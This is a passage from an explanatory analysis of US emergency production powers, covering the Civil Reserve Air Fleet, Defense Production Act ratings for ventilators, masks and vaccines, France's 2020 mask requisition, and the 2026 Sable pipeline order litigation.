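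The last row of the table is a paid reserve. The state pays the firm $3.30 a year to keep the filter and buys it for $15 if an emergency comes. On average this costs the state $4.80 a year, the same as promising to pay $48 in an emergency. The firm gets its money in advance and doesn't have to trust anyone, but the state has to check that the filters are really there. The Cipro contract included a small arrangement of this kind. Bayer agreed to rotate the government's stock to keep the tablets fresh, a service the health department valued at an extra 30 percent.

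American law today discourages storage less than the example suggests, because the Defense Production Act no longer allows requisition and buyers pay the usual price on rated orders. But the Act still bars people from hoarding materials the President has designated as scarce. If the government took stocks under another law, the owner could lose much of the difference between $15 and $80 under the rule from the wartime tugboat case.

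Fear of controls can make users hold too much stock and dealers too little. In the wartime copper shortage, manufacturers who feared rationing hoarded metal for their own factories, because a ration would have stopped their production lines. The firm with the filters is a dealer, since it stores them to sell. A hospital that remembers how France requisitioned masks in 2020 might hold too many or too few.

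### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet

The longest-running American example of a paid reserve is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines promise to provide the military with aircraft and crews in an emergency. AFP's *US mobilizes commercial airlines for Afghan exit in rare crisis measure* (2021) dates the program to 1951 and traces its origins to the Berlin airlift, which supplied the blockaded city in 1948 and 1949. Airlines join voluntarily, and in return they can compete for government contracts to fly troops and cargo in peacetime.

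Airlines keep flying their aircraft on their usual routes until the government calls them up, so the reserve costs far less than a stockpile would. According to the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, each aircraft must be registered in the United States and have four flight-deck crews. In August 2021, 24 airlines had 450 aircraft in the programme, including 268 long-range international ones.

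The military can call the fleet up in three stages, depending on the crisis:

1. Stage I is for minor regional crises and humanitarian relief.
2. Stage II is for a major regional war.
3. Stage III is for national mobilisation.

The head of the military's transport command decides when to activate the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, with the Defense Secretary's approval. Airlines then have 24 to 48 hours after being assigned a mission to have an aircraft ready, according to Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. The military chooses the missions, while the airlines continue to operate and maintain their aircraft under civilian rules. With a seizure, by contrast, the state may not know how to run the machine it acquires.

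The military has called on the fleet in three crises. On 18 August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, it activated Stage I, which covered 17 passenger and 21 cargo aircraft. It added Stage II on 17 January 1991, without warning the airlines, and could then use up to 77 passenger and 39 cargo aircraft. Some airlines volunteered more, much as tanker owners chartered their ships to the Royal Navy for the Falklands campaign. The military used the fleet again for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the evacuation of Afghanistan in August 2021, when the Defense Secretary activated Stage I for 18 aircraft from six airlines. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that these aircraft would carry evacuees from bases outside Afghanistan and not fly into Kabul.

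An airline can use the filter firm's arithmetic to decide whether to join. Three crises in 70 years is about one every 23 years, so if each call-up cost an airline $100 million in cancelled flights and lost customers, the average would be a little over $4 million a year. An airline that earned more than that from peacetime government flying would gain by joining.

That calculation depends on past experience, which has favored airlines. Demand for travel fell during the Gulf War, and in 2021 the pandemic had left many long-haul aircraft underused, so the airlines gave up less than they would have in a good year. The military has never activated Stage III. A long war would take far more aircraft for much longer, and some airlines might then decide that breaking the agreement was cheaper than keeping it. The government could still use its priority powers over civil transport if they did. There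 may also be fewer suitable aircraft. In November 2026 the general in charge of air transport warned that manufacturers were building too few widebodies, the large twin-aisle jets, according to Aviation Week's *USAF*.

### Satellites and munitions

The U.S. Space Force has copied the idea for satellite services such as communications and imagery. Under its Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve, companies agree in peacetime contracts on what they will provide in a crisis. The arrangement suits services that nobody can stockpile. But satellite firms take a risk that most airlines in the reserve don't. The military can keep airliners away from the fighting, as it did in 2021, while an enemy could target a satellite that serves American forces wherever it orbits. Satellite firms will want to know who pays for a destroyed satellite, and their other customers will want to know who gets the remaining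 capacity.

In June 2026 the Defense Department took a looser approach to munitions, after the war with Iran had run down its stocks. President Trump's memo of 11 June let the Defense Secretary set up voluntary agreements with private firms under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. The President can use that section only when conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes. Trump found that such conditions existed, citing limited production capacity and fragile supply chains (Jones, Stone and Chiacu, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains*).

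Section 708 mainly protects firms from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from planning their production together. Michael Cadenazzi, the official in charge of the policy, said the agreements would let companies "communicate and work together, essentially collude" (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). Firms might discuss shortages of solid rocket motors, for example, or how to qualify a new supplier of electronics. The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapons supplies* (2026) describes the move as the result of nine months' work.

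Cadenazzi compared the agreements to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet (Edwards, 2026, *Michael Cadenazzi*), but the resemblance is fairly loose. An airline in the reserve commits a set number of aircraft, gets access to government business in return, and knows what will trigger the call. The memo guaranteed the munitions firms no orders and set no quantity for them to deliver.

Competition among weapons makers protects the government as their main customer, so the Pentagon carries much of the risk if their talks turn into price fixing. As a safeguard, the Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would do the job. Other buyers have less protection, because section 708 gives a firm a defence against a claim for breach of contract if action under an agreement made under that section during an emergency was the main cause of the breach. An allied government waiting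 for missiles could be in much the same position as Eastern in 1966. Unlike the priority power, section 708 has no expiry date, so the agreements could continue even if most of the Act lapsed on 11 December.

Outsiders can't yet tell whether any of this has raised output. The Pentagon gave contractors 21 days to propose ways of making weapons faster. In September it was still keeping their plans private, according to *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons* (Oliverio, 2026).

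## Masks, ventilators and vaccines in 2020 and 2021

During the Covid-19 pandemic, American agencies used the Defense Production Act for medical goods on a larger scale than ever before. In *Agencies Are Taking Steps to Improve Future Use of Defense Production Act* (2021), GAO counted 73 rated contracts and orders between March 2020 and September 2021. Of these, 25 were for equipment such as respirators and ventilators, 20 for vaccine supplies such as vials and syringes, 17 for vaccines and treatments, and 11 for tests. France went further by requisitioning masks.

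A priority order can raise output by getting a scarce input to a factory with idle machines. Suppose a mill makes 100 tonnes of filter fabric a month, and each tonne is enough for a million masks. It sells 60 tonnes to one mask maker, 30 to a second and 10 to a firm that makes vacuum cleaner bags. If the first mask maker gets a rated order and takes the bag maker's 10 tonnes, the country gets 100 million masks instead of 90 million. If it takes 10 tonnes from the second mask maker instead, the total stays at 90 million and the second firm's customers get 10 million fewer.

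Officials seldom know in advance which of these will happen. Afterwards, the best clues are what the supplier was already doing when the order came and who went without the goods.

### General Motors

On 27 March 2020 President Trump told his health secretary to use the Defense Production Act to make General Motors "accept, perform, and prioritize" orders for ventilators. "GM was wasting time," the President said in a statement that day. Fogel (2020) reproduces the order in *President Trump Signs Defense Production Act Memorandum Regarding General Motors*.

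GM had already been working on ventilators for ten days. Just Auto's *GM Kokomo plant will ship first 600 ventilators by end of April* gives the timetable. GM's managers first spoke to Ventec Life Systems, a small ventilator maker near Seattle, on 17 March. GM approached its parts suppliers on 20 March and within 72 hours had a plan to obtain every part. Crews began preparing a plant in Kokomo, Indiana, on 25 March. GM was within weeks of starting production when the order came, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Orders GM to Make Ventilators Under Defense Production Law* (2020).

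The order specified no quantity or price. A rated contract on 8 April set them at 30,000 ventilators for $489.4 million, or about $16,300 each. CollisionWeek's *U.S. Announces Contract with General Motors for 30,000 Ventilators* (2020) reports that GM had to deliver 6,132 by 1 June and the rest by the end of August. GM delivered the last one on 31 August, according to General Motors (2020).

The order probably sped up the contract with GM. In his *Statement on Signing a Memorandum on an Order* (2020), Trump called the negotiations productive but said the virus left no time for the usual "give-and-take of the contracting process". The rating could also make suppliers sell parts to GM, as Michigan Public (2020) noted, but GM had a parts plan before it received the rating. The established ventilator makers may have needed this power more. Trump's adviser Peter Navarro said they had asked for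 priority on their own inputs, according to Medtech Insight's *Trump Uses Defense Production Act to Push Ventilator Materials to GE, Medtronic* (2020).

The 30,000 ventilators added to the total supply, and GM and Ventec deserve most of the credit. Making them took little away from other customers, because the carmakers had spare capacity that spring.

Timing was the bigger problem, because only a fifth of GM's ventilators were due before June and the first wave was projected to peak well before then. GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020) lists nine rated ventilator contracts for 180,906 machines, almost 80,000 of them from two partnerships between a ventilator maker and a carmaker. The health department later reduced two of the nine contracts because demand had fallen.

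### 3M

3M, based in Minnesota, makes N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out at least 95 percent of fine particles. It began raising production in January 2020 and doubled its worldwide output to 1.1 billion a year. GAO lists 26 March as the date of a rated health department contract with 3M worth $172.9 million, though GAO could not verify every date on its list. On 31 March 3M's chief executive said output was on track to double again within 12 months, according to the Star Tribune's *Trump invokes Defense Production Act on 3M N95 respiratory masks*.

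Two days later, Trump ordered officials to use the Act to acquire from 3M as many N95s as the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) thought appropriate (order quoted by the law firm Venable, 2020). 3M (2020) replied that it had been working with the administration "to do exactly that".

The main dispute was about exports. The administration had also asked 3M to stop sending American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America, as Brennan (2020) reported in *3M questions Trump order to halt respirator exports*. 3M objected that health workers there depended on the company and that other countries would retaliate, which could leave the United States with fewer masks. On 3 April Trump signed a memorandum against mask exports, and FEMA implemented it with an allocation order a week later.

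3M and the administration reached an agreement on 6 April. 3M agreed to import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mainly from its plant in China, and could keep supplying Canada and Latin America. FEMA told GAO that 166.5 million of the respirators it had ordered had arrived by 10 September.

These imports mostly put American buyers ahead of foreign customers in the queue. 3M was making about 92 million respirators a month, or 1.1 billion a year, of which 35 million a month came from American plants. The settlement called for imports of 55.5 million a month, nearly as many as 3M was then making outside the United States. Foreign customers did not lose that many, because output was growing and some of the masks may have come from stock, but they almost certainly got fewer than they would have otherwise.

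The new supply came from investment. 3M announced in May 2020 that two Defense Department contracts would let it make another 39 million respirators a month in the United States, and that an investment it was already making would add 22 million. GAO puts the government's share of the two contracts at up to $202 million.

American N95 production rose from about 46 million a month in March 2020 to 281 million. Four federal projects account for a little over 50 million of that increase, and manufacturers' own investments contributed to the rest. The priority ratings may have helped indirectly, because they came with purchases of more than 800 million respirators, which gave manufacturers a reason to buy machines. Ordinary contracts of that size would have given them the same incentive.

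The subsidies also depended less on the Act than press coverage suggested. By September 2021 the Defense Department had put about $3.1 billion into 60 projects to expand medical production, but only six of them, worth about $200 million, used Title III. The rest relied on other spending laws. Of six subsidised companies that GAO interviewed, five said the money let them expand faster than they could have on their own, and three said they would not have invested without it. These firms had an interest in praising the programme, but their accounts are still better evidence of added supply than exists for any of the priority ratings on masks.

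### One fabric and more than ten priority orders

N95s and ventilators both need meltblown fabric, a web of very fine plastic fibres that traps particles. It ran short in the spring of 2020. One company told GAO that its priority rating let it place a priority order with its fabric supplier and meet its delivery date. But a health department official said more than ten companies with such ratings were trying to buy the fabric at the same time.

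This was a smaller version of the copper problem of 1942, but this time officials did not create a higher priority grade. They helped the firms find other suppliers and other ways of making the fabric, which probably helped more than a higher grade would have.

Agencies also began meeting to discuss how a new rating would affect other buyers. A rating on liquid oxygen for hospitals, for example, could divert it from water treatment plants and rocket launch sites. Storms in Texas and Louisiana had cut the supply of a plastic resin used in both syringes and firehoses, so officials had to consider firefighters as well as hospitals.

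Few officials had experience using priority powers, as was also true at the War Production Board in 1942. The health department told GAO that only three of its 20 contracting officers had used Title I of the Defense Production Act before the pandemic. FEMA's office for the Act had four full-time employees, and many of the 26 people it borrowed needed training.

### The vaccine ratings

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and manufacture Covid vaccines, backed six candidates. All six had priority ratings, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccines*. By December 2020 officials had also rated 18 supply contracts for the vaccine companies, as GAO reported in *Operation Warp Speed*. A Navy captain who led the programme's manufacturing work compared the ratings to "head-of-the-line" privileges, according to DVIDS, the American military's news service. Fortune (2021) lists glass makers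 that had to give priority to vaccine vials and at least ten rated contracts for needles or syringes.

The companies, which benefited from the ratings, generally told GAO that the ratings had kept their supplies flowing. But the ratings did not end the shortages. Staff at one vaccine plant said they waited four to 12 weeks for items that used to ship within a week.

The output figures do not show much effect from priority ratings either way. Manufacturers released an average of 8 million doses a week from December 2020 to mid-February 2021, then 24 million a week from 22 February to 29 March. They had priority ratings throughout, so the ratings alone cannot explain why output tripled. Growing production capacity is a more likely cause. By November 2020 the government had made awards worth $12.8 billion for the first 600 million doses, and it agreed to pay all the companies except Pfizer for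 milestones they reached before regulators authorised their vaccines.

All six candidates had ratings, so there was no unrated American vaccine to compare them with, and the nearest comparison is with production abroad. Bown (2022), an economist, credits the rated contracts and the wider programme with hundreds of millions of doses by early 2021, but notes that plants in the European Union and India overtook American production shortly afterwards. The EU had no such priority power at the time and passed its crisis laws later, so ratings were not essential to making vaccines in bulk. They may still have brought forward the first American doses, when each week mattered most.

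Officials in the programme reported that the priority ratings were starting to crowd out makers of other life-saving medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine. Janssen, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary with one of the six vaccines, said companies might stockpile supplies unnecessarily for fear of losing them to a priority order.

The health department replied that worldwide demand was the main cause of the shortages, as manufacturers tried to make vaccine for more than 7 billion people in existing plants. That is probably true, but the ratings still determined which customers got less than they needed.

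### Tepezza

One of those customers was Horizon Therapeutics, which sold Tepezza, the only drug approved in the United States for thyroid eye disease, a rare condition that can damage sight. To fill the drug's vials, Horizon had booked production slots with Catalent, a contract manufacturer with a plant in Bloomington, Indiana, that also worked on Covid vaccines.

On 17 December 2020 Horizon Therapeutics announced that Catalent had cancelled production slots that were "guaranteed and contracted", because the government had ordered Catalent to put certain vaccines first. It said supplies of Tepezza would run short from the end of the month. Fierce Pharma could not establish which vaccine had taken the slots (*Horizon faces Tepezza disruptions as manufacturer Catalent tapped for Warp Speed*).

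About 2,000 patients may have gone without Tepezza for more than four months, according to CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption*. Horizon also postponed two clinical trials of the drug. Its shares fell as much as 10 percent on the day of the announcement, or about $1.5 billion for a company worth $15 billion, according to BloombergQuint's *Horizon Falls as U.S. Vaccine Production Crunch Hits Drug Supply*.

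The shortage hurt Tepezza's sales in early 2021 but came too late to affect those in 2020, which reached $820 million, according to Citeline's *Horizon's Tepezza Broke The Mold For 2020 Launches*. The drug had gone on sale in February 2020, so it earned about $75 million a month on average that year. At that rate, three months without it would put about $225 million of sales at risk. Some of those sales were only delayed, since patients could start or resume treatment later.

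In this case the order clearly changed which customers were served first. Slots for filling vials were scarce across the industry, so each one given to a vaccine was taken from Horizon or another customer. With thousands of Americans dying of Covid every day, putting the vaccine first was probably right, but Horizon and its patients bore the burden of a decision that benefited everyone else. Section 707 and the Omnia ruling left Horizon little hope of compensation from Catalent or the government.

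Horizon provided part of the solution. The Food and Drug Administration let it make more vials of Tepezza in each production slot, and the company began resupplying the market in April 2021, according to Eyewire's *Horizon Therapeutics to Resupply Market with Tepezza*. The extra vials added to the total supply, and a regulator could have looked for this option before the slots were cancelled.

### The Serum Institute and the American filters

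On 16 April 2021 Adar Poonawalla, the chief executive of the Serum Institute of India, asked President Biden on Twitter to "lift the embargo" on exports of vaccine raw materials (The Quint, *Adar Poonawalla Urges US to Lift Embargo on Vaccine Raw Material*). The company, the world's largest vaccine maker, needed American supplies such as filters and the sterile plastic bags used in production.

Poonawalla's complaint was mainly about the Novavax vaccine, of which his company planned to make 50 million doses a month. In Matters India's *Covid-19 vaccine why Poonawalla wrote to Biden* (2021), he says his stockpile would be 50 percent larger with access to American materials, and that the restrictions had not really been a problem until that month.

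The White House at first did not answer questions about the request. An official then said that the United States had not imposed "outright bans" on exports of vaccines or the materials for them, according to The Hindu's *Biden administration denies ‘outright ban’ on vaccine raw materials*.

Both sides had a point. The government had restricted exports of masks in 2020, but for vaccine materials it relied on priority ratings. For the Indian company's factory in Pune, the ratings had much the same effect as an export ban. An American filter maker could export to India once it had filled its rated orders, but when those orders took all the filters, the Indian company had to wait without knowing how long. It could not get a rating for its own production either, because Warp Speed's lawyers allowed companies to use ratings only for US government orders.

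On 26 April, the day Biden spoke to the Indian prime minister, the White House's supply coordinator announced that the United States was diverting its pending orders of vaccine filters to India (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). This is unusually direct evidence that India got the filters because the United States gave up its place in the queue.

The amount of vaccine India lost is much less certain. The 50 percent figure comes from Poonawalla, who had an interest in blaming Washington for delays. Novavax's vaccine was still in trials in India, so a larger stockpile would not have protected people there that April.

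Spending more to expand supply would have helped more than any change to which orders were filled first. Warp Speed spent over $18 billion on developing and buying vaccines but much less on expanding the supply of equipment and materials, according to FreightWaves' *US removes Defense Production Act ratings for some vaccines*. Filter makers need time to add capacity, so the money would have had to come in 2020.

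### France requisitions its masks

France requisitioned masks outright. A decree of 3 March 2020 covered stocks of FFP2 respirators, the European counterpart of the N95, the surgical masks held by manufacturers and distributors, and masks that French factories would make until the end of May. President Macron said that the state would distribute them to health workers and people with the virus. The government's main defence of the policy was that masks were scarce and should go to these groups rather than to whoever paid most.

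Mölnlycke, a Swedish medical supplier, served several countries from a warehouse in Lyon. In early March the French authorities seized several million masks there, including some meant for Italy and Spain, which were then among the worst-hit countries. France let foreign shipments go in early April, after the Swedish government protested.

The seizure added no masks to Europe's supply, and it gave any company with a regional warehouse a reason to locate its next warehouse outside France. The filter firm in the stockpiling example had a similar incentive.

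A French company that found masks in China in the first half of March 2020 could expect the government to requisition them on arrival. From 20 March, an importer could bring in up to 5 million masks a quarter without risk of requisition. An importer bringing in more could notify the health minister. If the minister did not respond within 72 hours, the government could no longer requisition the masks. The government kept these terms in article 12 of its general emergency decree of 23 March.

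France's head of customs, Isabelle Braun-Lemaire, later told a National Assembly inquiry under oath that mask imports had risen by 3,000 percent compared with 2019. This would fit a recovery in private importing after the exemption. But the figure does not separate private imports from those of the state, which was also buying heavily, and Chinese factories were reopening at about that time.

In the last week of April 2020, French supermarkets announced they could sell several hundred million surgical masks from 4 May, although they had received permission only on 24 April. A motion in the French Senate asked how they had brought in so many so quickly, and why the state had not requisitioned them under article 12 while health workers were still short of masks.

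If the supermarkets ordered the masks after the exemption, private importers had responded once their goods were safer from requisition. If the supermarkets already had the masks in March, they had hidden them from the state. Either explanation counts against the original decree. The government's decision not to seize the masks also suggests that it now cared more about securing future shipments than about requisitioning existing stock.

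The state's slowness as a buyer would have delayed some imports even without a requisition. *Masques* (Philippin, Rouget and Turchi, 2020), an investigation for the news site Mediapart, reported that the authorities had neglected offers to import masks. A Senate inquiry found that the government had known of the shortage since at least 13 March while officials publicly denied it, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Pénurie de masques*.

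The requisition therefore probably deterred private importing between 3 and 20 March, but the parliamentary evidence does not show by how much. The best sign of this is that the government exempted most importers after only 17 days. For masks already in France, the order gave health workers priority, as Macron had promised. That was a defensible use of a fixed stock, but applying the same rule to masks that had not yet arrived was a mistake.

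### Infant formula in 2022

In 2022 a recall by Abbott, a large American maker of infant formula, and the closure of one of its plants caused a national shortage. On 18 May President Biden found that formula ingredients met the scarcity test in section 101(b), and four days later the health department issued the first two priority authorisations. According to the White House's *President Biden Announces First Two Infant Formula Defense Production Act Authorizations* (2022), Abbott's suppliers had limited it to 75 percent of its normal sugar and corn syrup. Getting the full amount would let it raise production by a third, in line with the increase from 75 to 100 percent. Reckitt, which makes Enfamil, received priority for items such as single-use filters so that its plants could run at full capacity. Abbott's priority increased the supply of formula by putting it ahead of other sugar buyers,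 who presumably waited a little longer, just as the mask maker took the vacuum bag maker's fabric. The ratings could not reopen the closed plant, and the White House only forecast the orders' effects.

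## Gas and oil in California, 2001 and 2026

Two federal energy orders in California went further than the pandemic and infant formula orders, which mostly gave one buyer priority over others. In January 2001 the government made gas companies sell to a utility that might never pay them. In March 2026 it told an oil company to run a pipeline that state authorities had kept shut. Both orders relied on section 101 of the Defense Production Act, but the second depended on a much broader reading of the word "allocate."

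### Gas for a utility close to bankruptcy

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies gas and electricity to most of northern California. In 2000, wholesale electricity prices rose far above the retail rates the state let PG&E charge, and the company borrowed billions of dollars to cover the difference. In January 2001, rating agencies cut its debt to junk status and it began to default. Gas companies then demanded cash in advance or stopped selling to it.

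On 19 January, the last full day of the Clinton administration, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson ordered suppliers to keep selling gas to PG&E. He issued the gas order under the Defense Production Act and used a separate emergency power in the Federal Power Act for electricity. The orders were due to expire within days. On 23 January his successor in the Bush administration, Spencer Abraham, extended them to 7 February and then let them end.

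The order overrode the sellers' judgement about credit. Suppose a supplier could sell gas for $100 in cash elsewhere and saw a 30 percent chance that PG&E would never pay. Selling to PG&E on credit at the same price would cost the supplier $30 on average. The Commerce Department's rules for rated orders let a supplier refuse a buyer who cannot meet its regular payment terms. The gas order would have been useless with such an exception, because suppliers could have refused to sell to PG&E.

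PG&E's gas customers stayed supplied. It is hard to tell how much the order contributed, because state regulators also let PG&E pledge its gas customers' bills as security, which directly addressed the sellers' fear of not being paid. The utility filed for bankruptcy on 6 April 2001 and paid valid claims in full, with interest, under a reorganisation plan that took effect in 2004. The suppliers bore a serious, uncompensated risk, but in the end they lost little beyond the delay in payment.

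### The energy power in section 101(c)

PG&E served military bases, but the 2001 orders were mainly meant to keep gas flowing to homes and businesses. Congress had provided for civilian energy problems in 1975, after the Arab oil embargo, by adding subsection (c) to section 101. It lets the President allocate materials, equipment and services, or prioritize contracts for them, "in order to maximize domestic energy supplies".

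The President must make two findings before using this power. The first is that the materials, services and facilities are scarce, critical and essential to producing, moving or conserving energy, or to building or maintaining energy facilities. The second is that the energy work "cannot reasonably be accomplished" without the power. If steel pipe is short and a builder and an oil driller both want the same load, an official could put the driller first after finding that pipe is scarce, whether or not oil is, and that drilling could not reasonably expand otherwise.

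Subsection (c) does not require a finding about national defence. The Justice Department also thinks the limits in subsection (b) on controlling a civilian market do not apply, because subsection (c) operates "notwithstanding any other provision" of the Act. The Department of Energy (2020) has separate rules for findings under subsection (c) and for ordinary priorities and allocations.

### The Santa Ynez order

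Sable Offshore, a Houston company, operates three oil platforms off Santa Barbara and the pipelines that carry their oil about 120 miles inland. In May 2015, the onshore line, then owned by another company, burst because of corrosion and spilled more than 120,000 gallons of crude, and the system shut down. A 2020 consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces, required the State Fire Marshal's approval for any restart.

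Sable bought the system from ExxonMobil in February 2024. In July 2025 a state judge, Donna Geck, issued an injunction requiring Sable to obtain every necessary approval and then give ten court days' notice before restarting, according to KEYT's *Judge upholds stop to Sable Offshore's oil restart plans* (2026). The Fire Marshal refused approval that October. On 12 December Sable's lawyers asked the Energy Department to order the company to operate.

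Energy Secretary Chris Wright did so on 13 March 2026, and oil was moving the next day. The Department of Energy's *Pipeline Capacity Prioritization and Allocation Order* (2026) cites both subsection (a) and subsection (c). Its main terms are:

- Sable must "immediately prioritize and allocate" pipeline transport for oil from the platforms.
- It must begin performing transport contracts at once, including any it signs later, and must accept them until the pipeline is full.
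- Those contracts take priority over contracts to move the same oil by another route.
- Anyone shipping oil from the platforms must prefer the pipeline to trucks, ships or other pipelines, up to its capacity.
- Sable must report its volumes every month, and the order lasts until the conditions behind it ease or the department changes it.

Unlike an ordinary rated order, the order names no buyer, quantity, price or delivery date. It makes the findings for subsection (c) in a single sentence that closely follows the statute and gives no figures. Its evidence of need is President Trump's 2025 declaration of a national energy emergency, in which he blamed the policies of West Coast state and local governments. The department's press release, *Secretary Wright Directs Sable Offshore to Restore the Santa Ynez Unit* (2026), adds that those policies had left American forces dependent on foreign oil.

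### The federal argument

Ten days before the order, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, argued that it would override state law. The office's *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026) starts from the rule that federal law prevails over conflicting state law. An order has the same force if Congress authorised it, so the dispute is about what Congress authorised.

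The opinion relies on the Act's broad definitions of the services and facilities that the President may allocate. Services include any effort needed to produce an industrial resource, so on this reading the President can allocate productive capacity itself and therefore order a firm to produce. The opinion cites a Texas federal court that read the allocation power as allowing President Trump to keep meat plants open during the pandemic and as overriding injury claims under state law.

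The Office of Legal Counsel also relies on the liability shield in section 707, which covers "damages or penalties". It reads "penalties" to include fines and imprisonment for contempt of court, so on that reading Sable could ignore the consent decree's restart conditions without punishment. The Office calls the Act "the Nation's necessity defense to state law" and adds that courts probably cannot review the finding of necessity, since subsection (a) lets the President decide what he "shall deem" necessary. That argument is weaker for subsection (c), where Congress required specific findings.

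The opinion accepted Sable's account of the facts without checking it. It also advised that the order name the state laws it overrides, to remove doubt. Wright's order describes California's rules as obstacles but never tells Sable to disregard them. The government therefore has to show that Sable could not obey both the order and state law. The opinion says that if Sable could do both, state law "would not necessarily be preempted".

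### The objections

California sued on 23 March and refiled in another federal court a week later. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the Act reorders contracts but does not displace state safety law, property rights or court orders. It also disputes the findings, arguing that the platforms would produce at most 50,000 barrels a day, a fraction of a percent of the domestic market, and that the country had no shortage of crude, although war in the Middle East had raised prices. These points answer the claim of a national emergency well, but they respond less directly to subsection (c), which concerns whether the transport service is scarce.

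Linda Krop, chief counsel of the Environmental Defense Center, a Santa Barbara group that has sued Sable, objected that the company had no military contracts and was producing nothing when the order came. "So there was nothing to prioritize," she said in Fernandez's *Trump expands federal power over energy production as Sable pipeline fight continues*. The lack of a military contract probably does not invalidate the order, because the priority power covers contracts between private firms and subsection (c) does not require a defence purpose. The lack of any competing contract is a bigger problem, because a priority has to be over something. The government replies that the order covers future contracts and also allocates a facility, which does not require a contract.

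### The rulings

Judge Geck refused to lift her injunction in February, before the federal order, and again on 17 April, but the oil kept flowing. The April ruling was the first on whether the order let Sable avoid state law, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Sable Offshore's Federal Defense Falls Flat in Santa Barbara Court* (2026). She held that nothing lets a company under such an order "violate other laws", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California judge rebukes Trump-backed plan that bypasses state authority* (2026).

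Two other rulings that spring addressed separate questions. In May, a court dismissed a challenge to the federal decision on the offshore production plan, according to the Justice Department (2026). In June, a state appeal court upheld an injunction the California Coastal Commission had won against Sable's pipeline work (Green, 2026).

On 14 July federal judge Dolly Gee dismissed Sable's suit against Santa Barbara County, which had refused to transfer permits to the company. Sable had shown no contracts that would have to give way to prioritised ones, so it could not claim that the refusal stopped it from obeying the order. Gee rejected the argument that the Act applies even without such contracts, but did not decide whether an order can override state law. The dismissal was without prejudice, so Sable may sue again.

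Another judge in the same federal court, Stephen Wilson, sided mostly with the government on 19 August. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. Wright* lists what he ordered:

- He refused California's request to suspend Wright's order.
- He declared that the order bars the state parks department from suing to stop Sable from running the onshore pipeline. The company's easement across four miles of Gaviota State Park had expired in 2016.
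- He changed the consent decree so that the federal pipeline regulator replaced the State Fire Marshal. The decree kept the substance of the state's safety conditions.
- He fined Sable $1.449 million for violating the decree.
- He sent a related environmental case back to the state court in Santa Barbara.

Wilson wrote that the order overrides any state law "that conflicts with Sable's ability to operate the onshore pipeline", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge allows controversial oil company to continue pumping* (2026). But he found that Sable had broken the decree "without justification", as quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal judge allows Sable Offshore to continue California pipeline operations*. The fine is hard to reconcile with the Office of Legal Counsel's view that section 707 would protect Sable from penalties under the decree.

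The two federal judges also disagreed about *Hercules v. United States*, in which makers of the herbicide Agent Orange tried to recover from the government what they had paid to settle veterans' claims. Gee cited the appeal court's 1994 decision to support her view that the Act is about giving some contracts priority over others. Wilson thought the decision covered only liability that arises from reordering contracts, and disagreed with it if it meant that section 707 never covers injury claims. Lawyers quoted in Goldberg (2026), *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States*, could recall no federal appeal court ruling on whether the Act overrides state regulation of energy projects.

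California appealed on 20 August to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Twenty other states have filed briefs supporting California, according to the Environmental Defense Center's *Environmental Groups Oppose Trump Administration Order Facilitating Restart of Failed Oil Pipeline* (2026). The appeal was still pending in mid-November. Environmental groups and the state have separately asked the same court to block the federal approval of Sable's restart plan, according to Konnath's *Feds Swiped State Power For Calif. Pipeline, 9th Circ. Told* (2026).

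### How far allocation stretches

The 2001 gas orders fit the ordinary meaning of allocation. Several buyers wanted a limited quantity of gas, and the government decided that one of them would get some. It forced sellers to accept a customer they distrusted, but it neither made them produce anything nor exempted them from other laws.

The Santa Ynez pipeline can carry up to 200,000 barrels a day, four times what the platforms are expected to send through it. No shipper was competing for space, so there was nothing to divide, and the order works only if "allocate" means "put to use." The Commerce Department's rules give this reading some support, because an allocation directive can require a firm to do something. The priority power already lets the government require unwilling firms to accept work. But Congress attached much stricter conditions to the main powers over production it granted,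 such as the existence of a war or an order placed exclusively for the armed forces. The judges in the steel and De Keyser cases refused to let governments avoid conditions of that kind by relying on a more general power.

Even if allocation includes an order to operate, that order does not necessarily override every conflicting law. Suppose officials tell a haulier to put vaccines ahead of other cargo and deliver them by noon, which the lorry can do only by breaking the speed limit. On the government's reading, the order overrides the speed limit, while on Geck's the haulier drives at the legal speed and arrives late. Ordinary rated orders rarely raise this problem, because a supplier must refuse a date it cannot meet and offer a later one. Wright's order demanded immediate performance, which created much of the conflict with the state's approval process.

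The state park may be the hardest part for the government to defend. Using someone's land without a current easement resembles requisition, which the Act no longer allows. If the Ninth Circuit upholds Wilson on this point, the allocation power will let the government do some of what it could do under the requisition power before Congress took that power away.

Sable also asked for the order, whereas the gas companies in 2001 were resisting a sale. Being compelled gives a willing firm legal protection, as it probably did for the liner companies in 1982. The officials who issue such an order hear mainly from the firm that wants it, and the burdens fall on regulators, landowners and neighbours outside the transaction.

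The order has not secured Sable's business. The Justice Department put the flow at about 30,000 barrels a day in May, while Oil & Gas Journal's report on the August ruling put production at about 6,000 barrels a day from six wells. In October the Chevron refinery that had been processing all of Sable's oil stopped buying it because of maintenance. On 9 November Sable warned that it might run short of money before the end of the year, although it had found three smaller buyers, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Red Flag for Sable Offshore as Chevron Refinery That Processes Its Oil* (2026). The order directs Sable to move oil and shippers to use a particular route, but does not require any refinery to buy the oil.

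### The Interior Department gets the same powers

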